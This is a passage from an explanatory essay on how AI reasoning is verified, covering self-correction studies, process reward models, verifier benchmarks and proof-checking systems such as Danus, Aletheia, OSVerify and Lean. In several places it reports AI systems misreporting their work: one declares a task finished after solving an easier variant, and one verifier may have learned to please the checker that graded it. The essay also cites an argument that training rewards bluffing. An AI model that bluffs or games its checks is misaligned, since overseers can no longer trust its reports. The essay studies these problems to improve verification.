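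One test exposed an unwritten assumption that the program must be able to return to its idle state from every phase. One phase had no way back, and Gilda and Gilda decided that it was meant to be final and changed the test. This is a good use of testing, but it checks whether the code matches its specification. A program that correctly calculated the mean could pass an equally long set of tests written for the mean.

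In preliminary trials, Gilda and Gilda connected the scaffold to GPT-4o on machine-learning engineering tasks. They report fewer execution errors but give no figures. They leave tests on logic problems, including the FOLIO set that Zheng and colleagues used, for later work. Researchers could test the scoring directly by collecting a few thousand claims from real chains, scoring each by the minimum and by the product, and having people or programs establish which claims are true. If claims scored 0.95 by the minimum are true less often when their chains are longer, the product should replace the minimum.

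## When a check is independent of the guess

The generator is the model that proposes an answer, and the verifier is the model, program or person that accepts or rejects it. A check is independent of a guess when the verifier's errors don't coincide with the generator's. Someone who adds a long column of numbers from the top may well repeat a slip if they check the sum the same way, but probably won't if they add from the bottom. Gilda and Gilda don't let a model promote its own claims, because its errors in checking may coincide with its errors in guessing.

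### What acceptance is worth

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals, of which 300 are right. A verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The table shows what remains after one check and after several kinds of second check with the same acceptance rates.

| | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Accepted by one check | 270 | 210 | 56% |
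| Accepted by a second, independent check too | 243 | 63 | 79% |
| Accepted by a second check that shares some errors | 243 | 126 | 66% |
| Accepted by a second check with identical errors | 270 | 210 | 56% |

Two checks are independent here if a wrong proposal that passed the first is no more likely than any other wrong proposal to pass the second, and the same holds for right proposals. In the fourth row, the second check accepts 60% of the wrong proposals that passed the first. In the last row it accepts all of them, so it adds nothing, however carefully it is done.

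The same calculation is shorter in odds. Each independent check that a proposal passes multiplies its odds of being right by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The odds go from 3:7 to 9:7 and then to 27:7.

Overlap between a verifier and the generator weakens a check just as overlap between two checks does. The 30% figure might come from a test on other people's mistakes. If the verifier accepts 80% of this generator's mistakes, 560 wrong proposals pass along with the 270 right ones, and only 33% of the accepted proposals are right. So we can't infer how well a model checks its own work from its score as a judge of other people's.

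### Second thoughts in one chain

Models often reconsider an answer in the same chain of thought that produced it, with the answer and the reasons for it still in context. Of all the ways people set up a check, this is the least independent.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) measured the effect of such reconsidering. They collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight reasoning models working on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that gave a candidate answer. People reviewed 426 of these marks and agreed with 94% of those they reviewed. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection.

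More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These numbers understate how useful reflection is. Most of the first answers were right, and a good verifier would confirm those. A chain can also reflect many times, so if it corrects a mistake and then confirms the new answer nine times, only one of its ten reflections counts as a correction. The number of wrong first answers that the model later corrects would be more informative.

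In another experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. By this rough measure, about 19 in every 100 first answers were wrong, and letting the model continue repaired about four of them, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones. The detector can stop a chain at the wrong line, so the true number of repairs may be lower, but either way most of the mistakes remained.

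The study doesn't count checks that come before the first candidate answer. DeepSeek-R1 spelled out DEEPSEEK and tested each letter before it reached an answer, so Kang and colleagues would credit the result to the first try.

In the same study, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training with an outcome reward therefore barely improved these two models' ability to correct an answer they had already given, though it may still teach a model to check as it goes.

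Training models on examples of successful corrections didn't help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on chains for the same 6,000 problems. They varied the share of chains in which a right answer replaced a wrong one, from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, the models corrected a wrong candidate answer at the next attempt only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. Models in the main study also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where errors were more likely.

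### Reviewing a finished answer

A developer can instead ask the model to review its answer in a separate turn. Early reports found that this improved results, but in 2023 Huang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the gains came from using the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. Without the key, review lowered accuracy. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two.

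An accurate model has a lot to lose from a review. If its accuracy is A, and the review repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, accuracy rises only if

(1 − A) · r > A · s

When A = 0.955, the model must be more than 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one for the review to raise accuracy. A reviewer that repairs a third of the wrong answers still lowers accuracy if it also spoils 2% of the right ones.

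Those models are old. A review can fail because the model can't recognize the error or because it is less critical of its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partial answer. Fourteen models not trained to reason at length had an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%, roughly the share of errors they could correct in the user's text but left alone in their own. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

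The models could therefore reject the error, but usually didn't when the text appeared to be their own. This is evidence against the claim that language models can't tell a bad step from a good one. It also suggests an easy way to make a check more independent: show the model its own answer as though somebody else had written it. This removes the tendency to accept its own errors but not the gaps in its knowledge, since the same network still generates and checks the answer.

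In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that psychologists use. The task had no answer key. In a well-known question from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy a published question.

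At the first attempt, 59 of 256 questions (23%) were valid. The researchers told each model which of its questions had failed, had it explain the failures and write itself advice, and then had it try again with that advice. The share of valid questions rose to 44%. But of the 120 failures the researchers had categorized, 97 (81%) were followed by another failure of the same kind. For example, a model might explain that it had copied an existing question and then copy one again.

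Software had already found the bad questions in this experiment, so the models' failures were in repairing them rather than detecting them. Among the retries that failed again, 88.8% of those made without advice repeated the old fault, compared with 84.4% of those made with the model's own explanation. Writing the explanation evidently made little difference to what the model did next.

Some of the repetition could be chance, because two failures in a row will often match when one kind of fault accounts for most failures. The marking was also imperfect. Three language models judged every question, and a question failed if any of them rejected it. Their combined verdicts agreed only moderately with people's (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These three models were also among the eight that wrote the questions, so the marking wasn't fully independent of the writing.

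### Cutting the chain and writing the rest again

A model can also test its answer without judging it. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut a finished chain of thought at 75% of its length, had the model regenerate the rest, and checked whether it reached the same answer. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones for all five models and on all four benchmarks. The table gives the percentages for two of the models.

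| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B, right answers | GPT-OSS-120B, wrong answers | Nemotron2-9B, right answers | Nemotron2-9B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0 | 22.3 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 87.8 | 48.1 | 79.3 | 49.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5 | 61.7 | 69.5 | 43.2 |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 54.7 |

Iwase and colleagues use this to improve majority voting over many chains. They give more weight to an answer that reappears after the cut than to one that appears only once in its pair.

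A case with two possible answers shows why this helps. Let π be the chance that a chain reaches the right answer, r_C the chance that a right answer comes back and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. When the two answers in a pair differ, each gets the same small vote, so these pairs cancel out. The pairs that agree on the right answer make up a share π · r_C of the total, and those that agree on the wrong one make up (1 − π) · r_W. With enough chains, the right answer wins if π · r_C is larger than (1 − π) · r_W, which rearranges to

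π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

Ordinary majority voting needs π to be above one half. With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science problems, the threshold drops to 0.223 / (0.660 + 0.223), or about 0.25, so the method can find the right answer even when most chains are wrong. Real questions usually have more than two possible answers, and the rates differ between questions, so 0.25 is only a guide. The method matched the best accuracy of majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

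Rewriting the ending is only a partly independent check, because the same model writes the new ending and builds it on the first three-quarters of the old chain, including any mistake there. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers. The ratio of the two acceptance rates is about 1.5 on those problems, compared with about 3 on the science problems and in the invented example.

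The method works because a model's slips tend to lead to different wrong answers. If a misconception leads the model to the same wrong answer every time, that answer will remain after every cut. Gilda and Gilda's objection to majority voting applies here too.

### Reading the model's internal computation

Iwase and colleagues compared their method with others that estimate a model's confidence. Some of these use the model's token probabilities, which don't appear in the text. The score in the next table is the chance that a right chain gets a higher value than a wrong chain for the same problem, counting ties as half, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the method of cutting and rewriting, this score equals 0.5 + (r_C − r_W)/2.

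| Signal | GPT-OSS-120B, science | GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | Ministral3-14B, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer come back after a cut? | 0.719 | 0.669 | 0.652 |
| Token probabilities over the whole chain | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.318 |
| Token probabilities near the end | 0.565 | 0.703 | 0.349 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.469 |
| Confidence from 0 to 100, in words | 0.516 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

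Asking the models how confident they were barely helped to tell their right chains from their wrong ones. Ministral's token probabilities were higher on the wrong chain more often than on the right one. A model can evidently write a mistaken argument so fluently that the writing doesn't reveal the mistake. Cutting and rewriting had the best score in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but the end-of-chain probabilities scored higher for GPT-OSS-120B on the AIME.

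In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced some of a small Llama model's components with versions whose activations are easier to interpret. For each step in a chain of thought, they drew a graph of how the model's internal features influenced one another and the next token. They then trained a classifier to tell right steps from wrong ones using properties of these graphs, such as their size and how densely their parts connect. The classifier detected errors well, and changing individual features sometimes corrected the model's reasoning.

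Such a verifier gets its evidence from the generator but learns to judge it from outside labels, so its errors can differ from the model's own. But the patterns that signalled an error in one kind of task carried over poorly to others. The method also seems better suited to finding faulty computations than false information that the model applied correctly. If a model has learned the wrong boiling point for a liquid, recalling it may look much the same inside the network as recalling the right one.

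### Training a model to check steps

Developers train a process reward model on solutions divided into steps, with a label y for each step, 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The network reads the problem and the solution so far and gives a probability p that the step is good. Training adjusts it to reduce

−[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

which is small when p is close to the label and grows quickly when the network is confidently wrong.

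In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI got the labels from people, who judged about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers chose to score a whole solution by the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct, rather than by the minimum, which Gilda and Gilda prefer.

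A generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model trained on step labels scored them. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the step labels may not explain the whole difference, though smaller experiments with matched data also favoured step labels. These figures count only right answers, so they don't show how often the chosen solution was free of mistakes.

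Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced an automatic substitute in *Math-Shepherd*. A model continues from a given step several times, and the step's label is either the share of continuations that reach the right answer, or 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

This label is much less independent than a human one, because it measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after the step. Gemma repaired or bypassed nearly all the errors that Jia and Mu planted in its GSM8K solutions, so the automatic scheme would have given those false steps an average label of about 0.96. A network trained on such labels learns to give high scores to errors that the labelling model can repair, and Sun and colleagues suspected this had happened in the networks they tested.

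Benchmarks with human labels for each step show this difference. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, and the verifier must identify the first wrong step or mark every step as correct. The score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that approves everything gets zero.

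| Verifier | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's reward model, with automatic labels | 31.5 |
| A Qwen reward model trained on OpenAI's human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked to criticise the solution | 61.9 |
| The reasoning model o1-mini, asked to do the same | 87.9 |

The two reward models also differ in ways other than their labels, so the 25-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. o1-mini's score is more surprising, because it had no special training as a verifier and still did far better than the models built for the job. Reasoning models can evidently be good at finding an error when asked for the first wrong step. Most did worse on VAIR, which asked only for a grade.

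### When checking is easier than producing

Separating the generator from the verifier pays off only if the verifier can do something that the generator can't already do. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement that a model gets from filtering its own output the generation–verification gap. For answers that are simply right or wrong, let π be the share of proposals that are right, and let a and b be the shares of right and wrong proposals that the verifier accepts. The gap is then the share of accepted proposals that are right, minus π:

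gap = π · a / (π · a + (1 − π) · b) − π

which simplifies to

gap = π · (1 − π) · (a − b) / (π · a + (1 − π) · b)

With the numbers used earlier, the gap is 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26. It is above zero only if a is greater than b, so a verifier that accepts right and wrong proposals equally often doesn't help, even if it accepts 99% of the right ones. The gap is also zero if π is 0 or 1, because a filter can't find a right answer that wasn't proposed or improve a set of proposals that are all right.

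Writing more proposals doesn't make up for a weak verifier. If each proposal has a π = 0.3 chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and a perfect verifier would find it. But with the verifier that accepts 30% of wrong proposals, only 56% of accepted proposals are right on average, whether the generator writes ten proposals or ten thousand.

A verifier must be even more accurate when the problems are hard. If only 1% of proposals are right, about 3% of those the same verifier accepts will be right. To raise that to 90% while still accepting 90% of the right proposals, it could accept at most about one in a thousand wrong ones. So a verifier that works well on school problems may be almost useless on research problems, even though it accepts the same shares of right and wrong proposals on both.

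Checking an answer is clearly easier than producing it when the answer can be tested directly against the problem's requirements. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes only a minute. The same is true of a completed sudoku or a program that has to pass a given set of tests. In these cases the verifier also runs a different computation from the generator, so their errors are unlikely to coincide.

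Many other claims are as hard to check as to produce. Confirming that no delivery route is shorter than the proposed one may take as wide a search as finding that route did. A model can check a birthday from memory only if it knows the date, and then it would have given the right one in the first place. This fits Song and colleagues' finding of little or no gap on factual questions. Checking can even be harder than producing, as it was for the models that graded VAIR's flawed solutions.

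### Judging research without an answer key

Engineers have to choose between experiments, and funders between projects, before anyone knows the results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make such choices in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, in *TASTE*. They had no answer key, so they compared the models' preferences with those of experienced researchers.

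Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four researchers to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

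Baig and colleagues measured how far other experts share these preferences by using the scores of the two researchers who hadn't talked with the first one. A discussion partner's agreement would have been poor evidence, since the two had just influenced each other. The outside researchers agreed with 77% of the preferences. Without the discussion and the filters, agreement was 53%, about the 50% expected by chance.

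Even this figure depends on an assumption about independence. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two experts each recognise it with probability q and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% then means that q is about 0.87. But the ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. If they share fashions, they could agree 77% of the time and be right less often than that, and no level of agreement among them would show it.

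The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and Baig and colleagues found that none of them clearly differed from chance. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 barely beat chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

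Part of the models' failure came from applying the wrong standard. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often did. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and its overall score come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs. Random guessing would get about nine right, so Fable 5 seems to have had a consistent preference that the researchers didn't share. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

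The comparison with people is also less even than it looks. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

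The gap remains in newer models. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With so few pairs, Astra's score may be bad luck, or it may come from the kind of misplaced standard that affected Fable 5.

Models do much better when they can check their guesses against real results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model used that result to design the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempt. Sherburn estimates that it needed 2.3 times less computing power for its experiments to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

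Comparing the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the original TASTE study and the tasks are different. But the difference in results is what we would expect from the arithmetic of checking. In TasteVal, a bad idea produces a bad result whatever the model believes about it. In TASTE, the model can check a proposal only against its own judgement, and here another Claude model had written every proposal it judged.

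## Systems that separate proposing from accepting claims

Experiments like those in TasteVal cannot settle most mathematical claims, so developers have built software that separates the generator from the verifier. The software stores the claims the verifier accepts, and later work may build only on those.

### One lemma in a graph of accepted facts

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for research mathematics. A main agent plans the work but does no mathematics. Three to nine workers, all language models, each try to prove one small claim at a time. A fresh copy of the verifier judges each submission. It reads the claim, the proof and any previously accepted claims the proof cites, but nothing about how the worker arrived at the proof. An accepted claim becomes a "fact", and the software links it to the facts it depends on. The links form a directed acyclic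 graph, a network of arrows that never loops back, so no fact can support itself.

Suppose that the target is to prove that the squares of two odd numbers never add up to a perfect square. (The example is invented, and far easier than the problems Danus works on.)

| Submission | Proof | Verdict | Facts in the graph afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma A: an odd square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 | (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 1 | Rejected, because 4k is missing | None |
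| Lemma A again | (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1 | Accepted | A |
| Lemma B: every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 | An even square is 4k², and A covers odd ones | Accepted | A, B |
| The target | By A the sum leaves remainder 2, and by B no square does | Accepted | A, B, target |

Lemma A was true from the start, so a verifier that checked only whether it was true would have accepted the faulty first proof. Between the two attempts, other workers could read about the lemma in a shared memory of plans, examples and dead ends, but they couldn't cite it as a fact. If someone later finds a fault in A, the software removes it and also removes B and the target, which depend on it.

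In one of six case studies, Danus had to revoke facts it had already accepted. Its proof about singularities, points where a geometric object isn't smooth, relied on a published paper with an erroneous definition of "nilpotent". The verifier assumes that cited literature is correct, so it missed the error, which human experts later found in the finished manuscript. The graph couldn't reveal the error, but it made it easy to find everything that depended on the bad definition. Danus then revoked 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof from what was left.

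The largest proof in the study rests on 664 facts, in chains up to 54 facts long. (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) gives 499 for the same theorem.) If each accepted fact had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a faulty proof, the probability that all 664 proofs were sound would be 0.999⁶⁶⁴, or about 51%. With a 1-in-100 chance, that probability would be about 0.1%.

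Liu and colleagues report only a handful of verifier errors, but their study doesn't establish the verifier's error rate, because the experts checked manuscripts and most of the 3,157 facts accepted in that run never appeared in one. Shurui Liu, who helped build Danus, lists occasional wrong acceptances among its limitations. The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because a claim with a faulty proof can still be true, as lemma A was.

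Errors can also enter after facts are accepted, because turning hundreds of them into a readable paper adds new claims, such as "it suffices to show", that no verifier has checked. In one draft, a key lemma was wrong although the facts it relied on were sound. Danus therefore sends the whole manuscript back to the verifier, which caught that error. In the largest case, the system declared the task finished after solving a version of the problem that allowed fractions, when the question asked for whole numbers. Checking individual steps would not have found this mistake, but the experts noticed it, and the system solved the right version after they pointed it out.

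### Aletheia's error rate on open problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses a simpler loop and works in ordinary prose. A generator writes a solution, a verifier criticises it and a reviser repairs it, until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that separating a model's finished solution from the thinking behind it lets the model notice flaws it had overlooked. They suggest that it may overlook them at first because training rewards bluffing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, or because a long chain of thought makes its conclusion look more probable than it should.

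Separate verification also lets the system decline to answer. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, and experts gave those solutions 98.3% of the marks on average. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level course exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct.

Its record on open problems is much worse. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on 700 questions by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

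| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia returned no solution as potentially correct | 488 |
| It returned one that people couldn't clearly mark right or wrong | 12 |
| It returned one with a fundamental flaw | 137 |
| It returned a technically correct answer to a question Erdős didn't mean | 50 |
| It returned a correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 solutions that people could grade, 137 (68.5%) were flawed, even though the verifier had accepted them all. The verifier still helped: leaving out the ambiguous cases, Aletheia failed to find a technically correct answer to 625 problems, and on 78% of those it returned nothing. But correct answers were so rare that the errors the verifier accepted outnumbered them. Most of the first-round graders were not specialists and worked quickly, so some of the 137 may have been better than their grades suggest.

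Eight of the 13 intended answers were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since the count mixes new solutions with successful literature searches and the database's "open" label was sometimes wrong.

The 50 technically correct answers are a different kind of failure, because every step in them may be sound. Aletheia hadn't received the database's conventions for technical terms, and it often used a legitimate meaning that made the problem trivial.

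### Verifiers that someone else checks

One way to improve such a loop is to train a better verifier. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a proof, list its faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Rewarding the model only for matching experts' scores had the usual weakness of an outcome reward, because it could give a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that weren't there.

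They therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and they made its verdict part of the first verifier's reward. The second verifier's average rating of the first one's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Because these ratings were also used as a training reward, some of that rise may come from the first verifier learning to write reports that the second rates highly. A generator trained against the improved verifier scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard American university mathematics competition.

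OSVerify divides the work in a similar way but doesn't require training. One agent breaks a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each error is imaginary, minor or substantial. The idea is that confirming an error is easier than finding one. Shurui Liu compares OSVerify with simpler methods by the share of invalid proofs each rejects while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All the methods compared use the same open model, gpt-oss-120b.

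| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research lemmas (First Proof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict from the model | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Majority of 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could stay within the 5% limit only by approving every proof. Each set has only 35 to 50 valid proofs, so the limit allows one or two wrongful rejections, and a different verdict on a single proof could change these figures substantially. Still, OSVerify beat voting whenever the two used the same number of tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain its advantage.

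OSVerify has also found errors in real papers. An early draft on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, passed twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify, running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error in the draft. It also found at least one nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify's developers chose these cases, which don't show how many errors it missed.

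Yifeng Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, takes the division down to individual steps. Before judging a step's conclusion aᵢ, a model must write out what the step relies on, so that

Γᵢ ∪ Σᵢ ⊢ aᵢ

Here Γᵢ contains the assumptions and earlier results from the proof itself, Σᵢ contains results from outside it, and ⊢ means "entails", with routine algebra and logic taken for granted. In the table's proof of the target, Γᵢ would contain lemmas A and B, and Σᵢ would be empty.

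Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the model can write a detailed derivation and support each outside result with a proof or a precise citation. It becomes "flawed" only when the model can point to an error and confirms it on a second look. Open, verified and flawed correspond to conjecture, established and refuted. A step that the model can neither prove nor refute stays open, but the system accepts the proof only if every step is verified.

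Sun tried this on 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged. A model asked about each whole proof at once caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a convincingly rigorous format. The step-by-step method rejected all ten, but it failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs. One of those assumed that a certain group was linear, which specialists take for granted but the model did not. The step-by-step method therefore caught two more invalid proofs, and a verifier that wrongly accepts a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject ten in a row about 6% of the time.

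### Recording beliefs about experiments

Experiments rarely settle a claim as firmly as a proof does, so a record of experimental claims needs degrees of belief. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes such a record, called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and then tests it. The probability can change only when the agent attaches evidence that passes a validation check. The software doesn't allow the label "supported" below 0.8 or "refuted" above 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it must shelve it and give a reason. A log records every change.

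The researchers used it to study which crystal structures a computer model of atoms favours, and why. In one run, the agent proposed a textbook-style explanation based on electron states at 0.50, and the evidence lowered it to 0.14. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. Ríos-García and colleagues seldom saw their agents make this kind of revision.

A comparison agent with the same model and the same calculation tools spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating a belief. That agent had no registry to update, so it may have revised beliefs without recording the change. The comparison used three runs per condition and measured what the agents recorded. It didn't test whether the protocol led to better answers.

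None of the hypotheses in the log that started with a probability above 0.7 was refuted, and the researchers acknowledge that the agent may not have tested them severely enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported". A rule that ties verdicts to probabilities can't ensure severe testing if the agent chooses both the starting probability and the test.

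### Voting on a million small steps

MAKER, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), has no separate verifier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* applies it to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER gives each move to fresh copies of a model, which see the current position and not the history, so they can't imitate old mistakes. It discards answers with warning signs such as a broken format, and accepts a move when it is k votes ahead of any other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, independently, and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. A run of votes that the right move wins contains m + k right votes and m wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong gives a run that the wrong move wins, and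 the swap multiplies the run's probability by ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The same factor applies to every run, so

P(right move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

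Raising the required lead by one vote adds about one model call per move and makes errors 99 times rarer. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

This is a strong answer to the claim that small errors must ruin long chains. But the prompts included the strategy for the puzzle, so the models only had to apply a known rule, and the position contained all the information they needed. In research, working out how to split up the problem is usually part of the problem. The formula also fails for any step that the model gets wrong more than half the time, because more votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win.

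### Lean as the verifier

A proof checker doesn't share a language model's misconceptions. AlphaProof Nexus, a system built on such a checker, has resolved long-standing open problems by itself, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes the system's basic agent, in which several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately, each reasoning in a chain of thought and editing a draft proof in Lean. After every turn, Lean tries to compile the draft, and if that fails, the error message guides the next edit.

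Lean lets a writer put "sorry" in place of a missing proof and then flags every theorem that depends on the gap, even indirectly, so guesses in a formal proof don't go unmarked. The writer can remove the "sorry" only by supplying the proof, whereas someone writing ordinary prose can delete a "probably" without checking anything.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses Lean to check how an agent divides up a proof. Suppose an agent splits a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n into a claim about even n and a claim about odd n. Before work on either claim begins, Lean must confirm that together they imply the original statement. If the agent left out the odd numbers, Lean would reject the split. OpenAI's October 2026 collection of results contained 121 problems in theoretical computer science, of which 22 lacked a complete Lean proof. Turing Agent finished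 three of these, one of which took about a hundred auxiliary claims.

The best-known Lean-checked results of that autumn include VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November 2026. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Short programs of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of larger tables. VP ≠ VNP states that no such programs exist for the permanent, because the number of operations needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions.

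### What Lean leaves unchecked

A person who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow the proof of VP ≠ VNP, but somebody still has to read the definitions. If the formal definition of a program had accidentally allowed additions but not multiplications, the theorem would have been easy to prove, and Lean would still have accepted the proof.

Such mistakes are common in machine-written formal statements. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all of Turing Agent's statements compiled, but only about 57% to 62% kept the meaning of the original. Chen and colleagues report that general coding agents did much worse. In a full proof, the system reviews the main statement before any work begins and then freezes it. To save time and tokens, it reviews intermediate claims only when an agent requests a review. A mistranslated intermediate claim can waste effort, but it can't make a correctly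 stated main theorem false.

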